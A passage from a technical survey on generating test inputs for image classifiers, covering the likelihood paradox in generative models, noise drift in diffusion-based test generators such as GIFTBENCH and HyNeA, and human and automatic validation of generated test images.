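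The same objective can guide a latent search. The program decodes z to an image G(z), computes obj for that image, and follows the gradient back through the decoder to z. Using the same VAE to generate and check the images is risky because a VAE can reconstruct bad images well, as it did with SINVAD's patchworks. A separately trained model is safer, but it has to assign low likelihood to invalid images, and many models do not.

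### Foreign images with a higher likelihood

Dola and colleagues chose digits and house numbers partly to avoid a known problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a flow model, on one dataset and computed the likelihood it assigned to images from another. They report it in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a more probable image.

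| Glow trained on | Test images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

In both cases, the model assigned a higher likelihood to images from the other dataset than to test images from the dataset it was trained on, a result known as the likelihood paradox. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the second gap amounts to about 3,300 bits per image, or a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. If a likelihood threshold were used to filter test images for a classifier of animals and vehicles, it would accept house numbers more readily than animals and vehicles.

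A VAE and an autoregressive model gave the same result, and averaging five separately trained Glow models did not remove it. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers, so Dola and colleagues could use that pair. They could not have set a useful threshold if the two datasets had been swapped.

### Why simple images score well

Suppose each pixel value independently follows a standard normal distribution, and the model has learned this perfectly. Foreign images have the same average but half the contrast, so their values have a standard deviation of 0.5. Apart from a constant, the log-density of a value x is −x²/2, which averages −0.5 for the model's own images and −0.125 for the foreign ones. This difference of 0.375 per value, over 3,072 values, makes the log-density of the foreign images 1,152 nats higher on average, because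 they lie closer to the point of highest density.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the real case similarly. They approximate the log-likelihood around the average image by a curved surface. If two datasets have the same average and the log-likelihood curves downward in every direction, the dataset with less variance scores higher. The average pixel values of house numbers and CIFAR-10 images are close, and the house numbers have less variance in all three colour channels. When the researchers made images greyer, which reduces the variance, the likelihood of both datasets rose, as the explanation implies. The analysis covers only a restricted kind of flow, and they call the approximation crude.

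A more general formula does not depend on the kind of model. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for the average log-likelihoods:

own images − foreign images = KL(foreign ‖ model) − KL(own ‖ model) + entropy(foreign) − entropy(own).

Entropy measures how varied a distribution is. In the example above, the first term is 0.318 per pixel value, the second is 0 because the model is perfect, and the difference in entropy is −0.693. The sum is −0.375, as before. Better training can only reduce the second term, so it cannot prevent the paradox when the foreign images are much less varied than the model's own.

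Kim and Yoon also raised the entropy of the foreign images directly, by adding random noise to house numbers and testing them on a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Without noise, the likelihood separated the two datasets worse than chance. With a noise standard deviation above about 0.01, it separated them almost perfectly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise near that level is barely visible and leaves the house numbers as readable and as foreign as before. The experiment suggests that likelihood responds mainly to fine detail. This may also help explain why PixelCNN++ rejected every DLFuzz test on MNIST, since DLFuzz makes small changes to clean digits.

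The effect also appears within a single dataset. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of model, including a flow, two autoregressive models and a diffusion model. Images with smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas ranked highest, and busy, textured ones lowest. They compared these rankings with a ranking by JPEG file size, smallest first, as a rough measure of simplicity. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for the diffusion model, where 1 means identical rankings.

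The ranking hardly depends on the training images. Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the CIFAR-10 image with the lowest density. The new Glow's ranking of the test images still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the fully trained Glow's ranking. The new model still ranked plain images highest, and it cannot have learned this from the variety of its data because it was trained on a single complicated photograph. Lu and colleagues do not claim to explain this preference.

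A likelihood penalty on the image therefore partly penalizes detail, even if every image belongs to the task. It scores a frog among leaves lower than a frog on a white background, although the first may be the better test. It also does little to filter out the shoes, which would probably score well against a plain background.

### Attempts to correct the likelihood

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* tests a well-known correction that adjusts the likelihood for the image's compressed size. The corrected Glow ranking still correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. Lu and colleagues conclude that such a correction can separate two datasets better without removing the underlying bias. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other corrections, such as dividing by the likelihood under a second model, but still treats the paradox as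 limiting how reliable likelihood scores are.

Kim and Yoon propose correcting the likelihood by adding noise to the image before the flow evaluates it. The less the image resembles its nearest match among stored training images, the more noise they add. They measure resemblance using features from a network pretrained on a large image collection. Across ten pairs of datasets, this put the likelihoods in the expected order. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, so all the information about the image's content came from the feature comparison, and a tester might as well use that comparison directly. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' study, in which validators based on distance generally did better than those based on density or reconstruction.

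### The typicality test

If an image can be suspicious because its likelihood is too high, a tester can reject unusual values on both sides. In their later work on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test for a batch of M images. The test computes

ε̂ = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training images |

and rejects the batch if ε̂ is too large. To find the limit, the program draws many random batches of M images from a validation set, which the model has not been trained on, and computes ε̂ for each. The limit is the value that 99% of these batches stay below, so the test should wrongly reject about 1% of genuine batches.

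The test needs batches because the likelihoods of individual images vary a lot, and those of different datasets overlap. Averaging over M images reduces the random variation by a factor of √M but leaves a systematic difference unchanged. Suppose the log-likelihoods of own and foreign images are both normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages lie one standard deviation apart. The test then rejects a single foreign image about 6% of the time, a batch of 2 about 12%, a batch of 10 about 72%, and a batch of 25 about 99%. The measured values show a similar pattern in several cases:

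| Model and training images | Foreign images | Rejected, M = 2 | Rejected, M = 10 | Rejected, M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
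| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

With batches of ten images, the test can tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, which was the original puzzle. The three rows for letters show that its success depends heavily on the model. PixelCNN gave letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothes, so larger batches did not help. They also did not help with a Glow trained on CelebA, which gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same likelihoods.

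Batch testing is awkward for test generation because a tester wants to know which images to discard, and a rejected batch may contain both valid and invalid ones. Images that are too simple can also offset images that are too complicated in the average. A more fundamental problem is that the test checks whether the batch could be a random sample from the model. A suite of classifier failures is deliberately not a random sample, so the test may reject it even if every image is valid.

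For a single image, the test checks whether the likelihood falls within a band, much like the band around the typical shell in latent space. A search can stay inside the band by adding detail in one part of the image and removing it in another. The band excludes both blank images and static, while a lower or upper limit alone would exclude only one of them.

### What the most probable images look like

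Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the most probable images of diffusion models in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. A normal sampler adds a little fresh noise after each denoising step. Their sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level, then continues without fresh noise along a path that leads to higher density. For a CIFAR-10 model, they compared its output with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

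The most probable images were not realistic. Switching at a high noise level gave blank images, switching at a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, and switching at a low level gave blurred photographs. The training data contained no cartoons. The ordinary sampler almost never produces these highly probable images, for the same reason that draws from a normal distribution with many coordinates almost never land near its centre.

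Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs from FFHQ, a collection of face portraits. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. They report a 97% correlation between an image's likelihood and how little information it contains, measured by PNG file size. That figure comes from 192 photographs at seven levels of blur, some very strong, so the range of file sizes was unusually wide. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 for unaltered photographs, which is probably closer to what a tester would see, though they used another dataset and JPEG files.

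This matters for the objective obj1 + λ·obj2 if obj2 is a true likelihood. A large λ moves the search towards blurred or blank images, which a classifier may well misclassify, so both terms can rise together. A threshold that only excludes improbable images does not prevent this. Reconstruction probability is a different quantity, but smooth images are generally easy to reconstruct too. A tester can reduce the risk by setting an upper limit as well as a lower one, or by no longer rewarding increases in likelihood once it reaches the level of typical training images. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) treats likelihood as a control for the level of detail in an image, which fits the evidence better than treating it as a measure of realism.

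### Reconstruction error as a cheaper guide

A tester can also skip the likelihood and check only how much an image changes when an autoencoder rebuilds it. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) uses this check in a related task, explaining the behaviour of a program that plays a game. The system takes a game scene and searches the latent space of a VAE for a similar scene in which some measure of that behaviour, such as the program's estimate of its future reward, would be clearly different. Like a test generator, it looks for images that change another network's output, and it can produce implausible ones.

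To measure plausibility, Yeh and colleagues decode the latent vector, encode the result, decode it again and compare the two decoded scenes. The VAE tends to replace unfamiliar elements with familiar ones, so a large difference suggests an implausible scene. They move the latent vector in the direction that reduces the difference. As a check, they sent 1,000 real scenes and 1,000 scenes from random latent vectors through the VAE repeatedly. The lower bound on the likelihood rose for both sets, mostly on the first pass.

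Yeh and colleagues tested the adjustment on maps from the strategy game StarCraft II, with 600 searches per method. They set a threshold for the difference using a separate set of scenes, which people had labelled as anomalous or not based on mistakes such as half-drawn units. The threshold classified 95% of new labelled scenes correctly, compared with 66% for calling every scene plausible. This is a better calibration than Dola and colleagues' use of clothing, because the labelled scenes contained the kind of mistake that the decoder makes.

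The adjustment helped one search method much more than the other. The first method moved in a straight line from the original scene towards a real scene with the desired outcome and stopped as soon as the outcome changed. The adjustment reduced its anomalous scenes from 20 to 4. The second method followed the gradient of the outcome, and its anomalous scenes fell only from 48 to 46. The methods also apply the adjustment differently, which may explain the gap. The first adjusts once at the end and tries several step lengths to find the best. The second makes a fixed adjustment after every step, with a weight of 1 compared with 5 for the outcome. Repairing a test image after the search may therefore work better than applying a weak correction during the search.

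The adjustment reduces the same VAE difference that is used to count anomalous scenes, so some of the improvement may appear only on that measure. The adjustment can also undo the desired outcome after a search has achieved it. With the straight-line method, the share of searches that succeeded fell from 69% to 67%. In test generation, replacing unfamiliar elements with familiar ones could restore the correct classification or turn the image into one of another class. The program would have to run the classifier again on the repaired image, and someone would still have to check that the expected label applies.

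## Do diffusion models remove the problem?

Diffusion models remove one cause of unrealistic test images. A VAE's decoder is trained on encodings that leave gaps in the prior, and a random draw from the prior can land in one. In a diffusion model, the added noise removes almost all trace of the training images, so the starting distribution is close to a standard normal whatever the images look like, and random draws do not land in such gaps. This may not hold for latents found by a search, because they are not drawn at random.

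### What a tester can change

Stable Diffusion starts from a noise tensor of 4 × 64 × 64 values, or 16,384 numbers. A text prompt guides the denoising, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. A tester can therefore search over the starting noise, the intermediate states, or the embedding (the list of numbers that represents the prompt or class).

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues present a framework, now called GIFTBENCH, that changes the starting noise and keeps the prompt. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) present HyNeA, which keeps the noise and the class and changes the intermediate states through an added network. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) search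 for noise whose image scores well on a chosen measure, such as darkness or beauty, but do not test classifiers. They treat the starting noise and the noise that the sampler adds at later steps as one latent vector, which would have about 836,000 coordinates with 50 steps.

None of these three methods searches the embedding. Other test generators reword the prompt, which according to Weissl and colleagues gives limited control over the image. A search that changed the embedding freely could reach vectors that correspond to no text, and the network was not trained on such vectors.

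### Noise of the right length

The typical norm of such a tensor is 128, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The plain average of two independent draws has a norm of about 90.5, which is 53 standard deviations too short. A tensor filled with ones has a norm of exactly 128, although it is not random. The table adds two more tensors that pass a norm check. The table's values come from calculations with the normal distribution, without running a model.

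| Noise tensor | Norm | Average value | Average fourth power | Average product of neighbouring values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | 128 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 0.008 | 3 ± 0.08 | 0 ± 0.008 |
| Average of two draws | 90.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| All ones | 128 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random mixture of +1 and −1 | 128 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary draw, sorted by size | 128 | 0 | 3 | almost 1 |

Checking the average value detects the tensor of ones, and checking the fourth power detects the mixture of signs. The sorted draw has exactly the right values but in the wrong order, so only a check on their arrangement, such as Hwang and colleagues' frequency-spectrum penalty, can detect it.

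The length itself is easy to correct. If a program mixes two independent draws with weights w₁ and w₂, dividing the result by √(w₁² + w₂²) gives a standard normal tensor again. Spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc instead of a straight line, has nearly the same effect because independent draws in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Samuel and colleagues tested such corrections on Stable Diffusion. They ran the sampler backwards on real ImageNet photographs to find each one's starting noise. Then they mixed the noise from photographs of the same class, either by following a path between two or by finding a centre of 3 to 25. Their own method looks for the path, or the centre and its connecting paths, with the most probable norms. They used a pretrained classifier to check whether the resulting image showed the class.

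| How the noise was mixed | Images recognised as the class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line between two | 0% | 50.6 |
| Spherical interpolation | 30% | 18.4 |
| Path with probable norms | 52% | 6.8 |
| Plain average of several | 0% | 54.9 |
| Average rescaled to the typical norm | 28% | 37.0 |
| Centre found on the sphere | 41% | 14.3 |
| Centre with probable norms | 67% | 5.5 |

Correcting the norm helps, but it cannot explain all the differences. The rescaled average and the centre on the sphere both have the typical norm, yet they do much worse than the best method. Spherical interpolation between two tensors of norm 128 also stays at norm 128, so the most probable path should be almost the same arc. Either the noise recovered from photographs did not have the usual norm, or something besides the norm matters.

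Noise recovered from photographs of one class probably has a common pattern, which would explain the rescaled average. Suppose this pattern makes up 4% of the variance in each tensor and the rest is independent. Averaging 25 tensors leaves the pattern intact but divides the variance of the rest by 25, so the pattern then makes up about half of the average's variance. Rescaling enlarges both halves equally, so the result has the right norm but is still far from random.

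A bad starting point can also make a later search fail. In a larger experiment on all 1,000 classes, Samuel and colleagues passed the mixed noise to SeedSelect, a program that adjusts starting noise until the image shows the requested class. SeedSelect took about 298 seconds per image when it started from random noise, and the classifier recognised 91% of the results. It never succeeded from plain averages. It reached 82% from rescaled averages and 94% from Samuel and colleagues' centres, where it took 54 seconds, including the time to find the centre. They acknowledge that their centres and paths may not give plausible images without SeedSelect.

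### What happens when a search optimises the noise

Noise optimisation can improve images. Eyring and colleagues used it with SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates an image in one step, and people preferred the optimised images to the originals in up to 77% of comparisons. Three of the four scores in their objective come from networks trained on human preferences, which steer the search towards images that people like. When they optimised only the fourth score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, the match improved but a separate aesthetic score fell from 5.65 to 5.48. Optimising all four raised the aesthetic score to 5.70. A test generator usually optimises a single network's errors, with no score that favours images people like. These comparisons cover the whole method, so they do not show how much the norm-based penalty contributed.

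Tang and colleagues prove that each small enough step of their search raises or maintains the expected score, provided that the score changes smoothly with the noise. The theorem does not cover realism. In their toy example, a diffusion model generates points spread evenly over a ring, but as the search proceeds, the points gather at the local peaks of the score. With image models, they found that the search occasionally gave high-scoring images that the original model would not produce. Their remedy is a penalty on improbable noise, based on how large sets of independent normal values behave.

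*MIRA* (2025) argues that regularising the noise is not enough, because noise tensors that are close together can lead to very different distributions of images. It proposes regularising the image distribution directly. The argument is consistent with Pasquini and colleagues' images of shoes, which came from latent vectors that passed a statistical test.

### Three kinds of generator in one test

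Maryam and colleagues ran the same genetic algorithm on a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. They prepared 100 starting vectors per generator and task and discarded those whose image the classifier already misclassified. For each remaining vector, the search kept a population of 25 variants for up to 250 iterations and stopped at the first misclassified image. Two people then labelled each image or marked it as invalid. An image counted as valid only if they agreed, so the images not counted as valid include those they disagreed on.

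Each cell below gives the number of misclassified images, then the number of valid ones, then the number that also kept the expected label. The figures are for the larger of two initial mutation sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
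| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The diffusion model produced the most usable tests for photographs of objects and the fewest for digits. On CIFAR-10, 43% of its failures were valid and kept their label, compared with 7% for the GAN. (According to the article's text, the diffusion model produced up to 32 times as many label-preserving images as the GAN on this dataset, but the counts are 37 and 5.) On house numbers, only 4 of the diffusion model's 95 failures were usable.

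The comparison does not isolate the effect of the generator type. Maryam and colleagues trained the VAEs on each task's own images, but they adapted a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on a huge collection of images. This prior training probably helped more with pizzas than with small grey digits. For ImageNet, they also adapted the model separately to each of the two classes. Assessors of the ImageNet images could also choose "another real-world object", which apparently counted as valid, so those images could meet the standard more easily.

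Although the prompt contained the correct class throughout, 36 of the 82 valid teddy-bear images no longer showed a teddy bear. This may be partly due to the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Maryam and colleagues lowered it from 3.5 for the starting images to 1.4 during the search, so the prompt had less influence while the search was pushing the image towards an error.

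The study found no clear evidence that larger mutations reduce validity or label preservation across all generators. With diffusion on house-number images, however, smaller mutations produced 15 usable tests from 66 failures, while larger ones produced 4 from 95. On CIFAR-10, the number of usable tests rose from 29 to 37 with larger mutations, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

### How far GIFTBENCH moves the noise

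GIFTBENCH's way of combining two vectors does not shorten them, because it copies the beginning of one and the end of the other without averaging. Its mutation can lengthen them. It replaces the noise z with

z + δ·ε,

where ε is standard normal noise and δ is the mutation size. The larger initial δ is the range of values observed in 1,000 noise tensors, divided by 1,000. For standard normal values, that range should be about 10.7, which gives δ = 0.011. A mutation of this size raises the typical norm by only 0.007, so even 28 in a row would leave the tensor well inside the shell.

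But GIFTBENCH doubles δ after every iteration without improvement. After four such iterations in a row, a single mutation moves a typical tensor 2.6 standard deviations beyond the middle of the shell, and after six, 38 standard deviations. A robust classifier makes such stalls more likely.

To prevent unrealistic images, Maryam and colleagues clamp each value to the observed range, here about ±5.3. They say preliminary experiments confirmed the clamp was essential, but give no figures for the search without it. Like other per-value limits in latent space, the clamp barely constrains the norm. After six stalls, when the norm is about 155, hardly any values exceed the limits. Shrinking the tensor slightly at each mutation would control the norm better.

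Weissl and colleagues also calculated the drift. They estimate that more than half of the tensors have a norm above the 99th percentile for ordinary draws after the number of iterations that GIFTBENCH typically needed in their experiments. However, they treat δ as a variance, while the published formula uses it as a standard deviation, and they swap the two mutation sizes. In the setting they call high, this makes an undoubled mutation about three times as large as in the published version, so they probably overestimate the drift when the search makes steady progress. Their other objection does not depend on the size of δ. The score does not penalise decoder failures, so the search can benefit from them.

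### HyNeA leaves the noise alone

HyNeA avoids noise drift by keeping the starting noise fixed. It builds on ControlNet, a method that attaches a trainable copy of part of a diffusion model to the frozen original. To make a test from an image of a pizza, HyNeA first draws random noise and uses it to generate a pizza that the classifier recognises. It then attaches the copy through layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the copy has no effect on the image. The copy receives the classifier's output as an input.

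The program generates the image again and computes

loss = pixel distance from the first pizza + cross-entropy for the target class.

Pixel distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. Cross-entropy is low when the classifier gives a high probability to the target class, such as a wrong label chosen in advance. The program traces the effect of every trainable weight through all the denoising steps, adjusts the copy to lower the loss, and repeats until the classifier's label changes. Each test image starts with a new copy.

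Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with GIFTBENCH and Mimicry on ImageNet, using three classifiers. Twenty people rated how realistic the images were and judged whether each image still showed the original class. The ranges given for times and image counts cover the averages for the three classifiers.

| Tool | Images rated | Class still present | Realism, 0 to 1 | Rater unsure | Seconds per test | Images classified per test |
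|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% | 64–98 | 17–25 |
| Mimicry | 20 | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% | 109–121 | 2,485–2,529 |
| GIFTBENCH | 4 | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% | 190–213 | 282–700 |

HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is large. The comparison with GIFTBENCH is much weaker, because it uses four images of pizzas and teddy bears, while HyNeA's ratings cover ten classes. Agreement between raters was only fair, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

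The three tools also used different generators. HyNeA used a recent diffusion model trained for ImageNet, GIFTBENCH used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Mimicry used a StyleGAN. People rated only the final images. To separate the effect of the search from that of the generator, they would also have to rate the images each search started from.

A diffusion model can still produce an unrealistic image from ordinary starting noise, because the added network changes how the model removes that noise. The size of this change depends on the learning rate, which sets how much the weights are adjusted at each step. Weissl and colleagues found that larger adjustments reached a failure sooner but visibly damaged the images, while very small ones took up to 20 minutes per test and improved quality little further. Choosing the learning rate therefore involves much the same trade-off as choosing the weight of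 a likelihood penalty, and the best setting differed between tasks. The pixel-distance term also keeps the image close to the first one, which should help preserve the label but limits how much a single test can vary.

### The cost of better images

Diffusion saves human work but takes more computing time. In Maryam and colleagues' setup, the diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to generate a CIFAR-10 image and the GAN took 1.7 milliseconds. The diffusion search needed fewer iterations, 14 on average compared with 26, but this barely reduces the thousandfold difference in time. If the program generates every image separately, each usable CIFAR-10 test takes about 26 minutes of image generation with diffusion and 15 seconds with the GAN. However, people have to inspect about 14 of the GAN's failures to find one usable test, compared with only two or three of the diffusion model's.

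HyNeA takes less computing time because it uses gradients to work out how to change the weights, so it needs far fewer images. But it also needs access to the inside of the classifier and enough memory to trace the effects of those changes through every denoising step. Weissl and colleagues estimate that running Mimicry's search with a diffusion model would take about 1,150 seconds per ImageNet test. On CelebA faces, HyNeA averaged 221 seconds and GIFTBENCH 1,217. Mimicry took 52 seconds with its smaller generator, but changed the classifier's answer in 1% of cases.

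One-step generators are another way to save time. Eyring and colleagues compared their method with DOODL, an earlier noise search that uses a 50-step model. Using the same score, DOODL needed 20 minutes per image and 40 gigabytes of graphics memory, while their method needed 10 seconds and 10 gigabytes. One-step models tend to give more uniform images, which is a drawback for testing. On a measure based on LPIPS, the similarity between images for the same prompt was 0.38 for SD-Turbo and 0.24 for the 50-step model. Optimising the noise with all four scores lowered SD-Turbo's similarity to 0.25, so a search can restore some of the lost variety.

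## How many generated tests do people accept as valid?

Both the generator and the search affect how many tests people accept, so a fair count requires comparing several tools under the same rules. Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators this way, using 220 human assessors and two automatic validators.

### Two assessors per image

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for house numbers (SVHN) and 20 for ImageNet. The expected label was always 5 for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella recruited the assessors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For a digit, an assessor picked one of the ten classes or answered that the image showed no digit. For an ImageNet picture, the choices were pizza, the class the classifier had returned, another real-world object, and no real-world object. Every survey also contained one image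 with an obvious answer, and Riccio and Tonella counted responses only from people who got it right.

Two people judged each image. Riccio and Tonella counted it as valid if both people assigned it a class and invalid if both said it belonged to none. They discarded the image if only one person assigned it a class.

Four of the five tools appeared earlier: DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which alter pixels, DeepJanus, which works only on digits here, and SINVAD. The fifth, Feature Perturbations, changes the outputs of a generator's early layers. Each cell below gives the number of images on which the two people agreed, then how many of those were valid, then how many of the valid ones also kept the expected label. The last number is calculated from the published percentages.

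| Tool | What it changes | MNIST, out of 100 | House numbers, out of 100 | ImageNet, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99 / 99 / 98 | 73 / 70 / 35 | 20 / 20 / 19 |
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 93 / 75 / 69 | 68 / 52 / 41 | 20 / 18 / 17 |
| DeepJanus | Control points | 96 / 96 / 89 | 76 / 46 / 4 | – |
| SINVAD | Latent vector | 96 / 96 / 56 | 74 / 67 / 6 | 10 / 6 / 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early generator layers | 94 / 93 / 50 | 75 / 61 / 28 | 20 / 20 / 20 |

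### SINVAD's images

Of the SINVAD images on which the assessors agreed, they judged 100% valid for MNIST, 90% for house numbers and 60% for ImageNet. Of those valid images, 58% kept the expected label for MNIST, 9% for house numbers and 83% for ImageNet.

The ImageNet percentages are based on very few images. The assessors disagreed about half of the 20 images, so the 60% is six of the ten they agreed on, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The 83% is five images out of six.

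Discarding disagreements also raises the reported validity rates. An image is valid only if a person can confidently name its class, and an image that one of two people cannot classify hardly meets that standard. If every disagreement counted as a rejection, SINVAD's rates would be 96%, 67% and 30%.

On house numbers, lost labels are a much bigger problem than invalid images. SINVAD's label preservation rate of 9% is no better than the roughly 10% expected if people had assigned the ten digits at random. Riccio and Tonella attribute the invalid images from latent-space tools to a lack of continuity in the latent space. The lost labels seem to have nearly the opposite cause, since a five can change into a readable one or three through a series of plausible images, and nothing in the search prevents this.

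### Changing the generator's layers

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, apply Feature Perturbations to BigGAN, a GAN that generates ImageNet photographs of a requested class. Suppose layer i of the generator receives the values aᵢ₋₁ and normally returns gᵢ(aᵢ₋₁). The search makes it return

gᵢ(aᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ,

where pᵢ contains one adjustable number for each value. The square root of the sum of all the squared adjustments must stay below a limit ε. Every adjustment starts at 0, and the search follows the gradient towards a chosen wrong label, so it usually finds a failure while the changes are still small. It uses only the first six of the generator's 18 layers, which control features such as the shape and position of objects. In the human experiments that Dunn and colleagues cite, people judged that about 80% of the tests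 kept their label.

The original version of the method, in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020), also multiplies each adjustment by the standard deviation of the value it changes. Without this scaling, an adjustment of 0.5 would be moderate for a value that normally runs from −1 to 1, but extreme for one that runs from −0.1 to 0.1.

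On ImageNet, people accepted all 20 images from Feature Perturbations but only six of ten from SINVAD. Both tools used the same BigGAN, so the quality of the generator cannot explain the difference. If the tools were equally good, all four invalid images would come from SINVAD's ten less than 1% of the time. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Feature Perturbations did better because it keeps the values inside the generator within the range observed during training, while SINVAD does not. The two papers on Feature Perturbations describe a weaker constraint, with a scale for each value and a limit on the total change, which makes extreme values less likely but does not exclude them. SINVAD's random mutations also tend to lengthen the latent vector, but Riccio and Tonella do not report norms, so it is unknown whether this contributed.

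The advantage is less consistent on small images. Feature Perturbations kept the label in 46% of the valid house numbers, far more than SINVAD, but in only 54% of the valid MNIST digits. The two tools used different generators on these datasets.

### Why pixel tools score better

People accept DLFuzz's tests as valid most often, but its task is easier. It starts from a real image and adds noise that people barely notice, so a readable five nearly always stays a readable five. Riccio and Tonella consider such tests more relevant to security than to ordinary use, where similar noise is rare. Pixel tools also stay close to their starting images, so Riccio and Tonella suggest generating new images with a latent-space tool, filtering them, and using them as starting points for a pixel tool.

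Larger pixel changes can reduce the validity of test images as much as an out-of-distribution latent vector can. DeepXplore's brightness setting turned some digits almost completely white or black, and people rejected 18 of its 93 MNIST images as invalid.

On house numbers, only half of DLFuzz's valid images kept their label, which is surprising because they are real photographs of fives with faint noise added. The photographs are small and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may also misread many unaltered ones. Riccio and Tonella do not report how people labelled unaltered images. SINVAD's 9% is still very low, but it is fairer to compare it with DLFuzz's 50% than with 100%.

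### Errors from before the search

A generator's own mistakes also lower the acceptance rate. In the 2020 experiments by Dunn and colleagues, five people voted on each BigGAN image before the search changed it. The majority rejected about 53 of every 192 images (28%) because the images did not show the intended class. Dunn and colleagues excluded these images, but a tester who doesn't will attribute the generator's mistakes to the search.

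Encoding and decoding an image can also damage it. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, the longer study of SINVAD, tested this on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. A ten-class classifier correctly labelled 67.4% of the originals, 59.5% of the images after a large VAE rebuilt them, and 32.6% after a simple VAE did. These results come from a classifier, not people, but they show how many errors can appear before the search begins.

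Validity is even lower among images that the classifier got wrong. For example, if 2% of a generator's images are unreadable, and the classifier errs on 90% of these but only 1% of the readable ones, it will get about 18 unreadable and 10 readable images wrong out of 1,000. Nearly two thirds of the failures are then unreadable, although 98% of all the images are readable. *DILLEMA* (2025) alters photographs with diffusion and large language models. People correctly classified 99.7% of its altered images overall, but accepted only 82.7% in a sample of 100 that the classifier had got wrong. A validity rate for all generated images is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among the failures.

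A better classifier probably increases the share of misclassified images that are invalid, because it makes fewer errors on readable images. Riccio and Tonella report that in their earlier work with DeepJanus, misclassified images were more often invalid when the system under test was of high quality.

### The two automatic validators

Riccio and Tonella compared the human judgements with two validators based on VAEs. DAIV, the check by Dola and colleagues, sets its threshold using a second collection of foreign images. SelfOracle, designed for self-driving cars, needs only the training images. A VAE reconstructs them, and SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed bell-like curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors. The tester then chooses a false-alarm rate. At 1%, SelfOracle rejects any image whose error falls in the top 1% of the fitted distribution. Riccio and Tonella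 chose 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject only one in 10,000 ordinary images.

Both validators accepted all 20 of SINVAD's ImageNet images, including the four that people agreed showed no real object. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to rebuild almost any combination of edges, colours and textures. The fragments in SINVAD's patchworks were familiar, and the reconstruction error does not depend on whether they form an object. DAIV also used celebrity faces as its foreign images for ImageNet, and the VAE could rebuild many of these too, so no threshold separated the faces well from the ImageNet images.

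On simple images, the validators made the opposite error and rejected digits that people could read. Every MNIST digit has a black background, so even faint noise there raises the reconstruction error. People could read all 99 of the DLFuzz digits they agreed on, but DAIV rejected 59 of them. SelfOracle accepted all 99 according to one published table, but only 85% of DLFuzz's images according to another. On house numbers, both validators rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's black-and-white digits that people could read.

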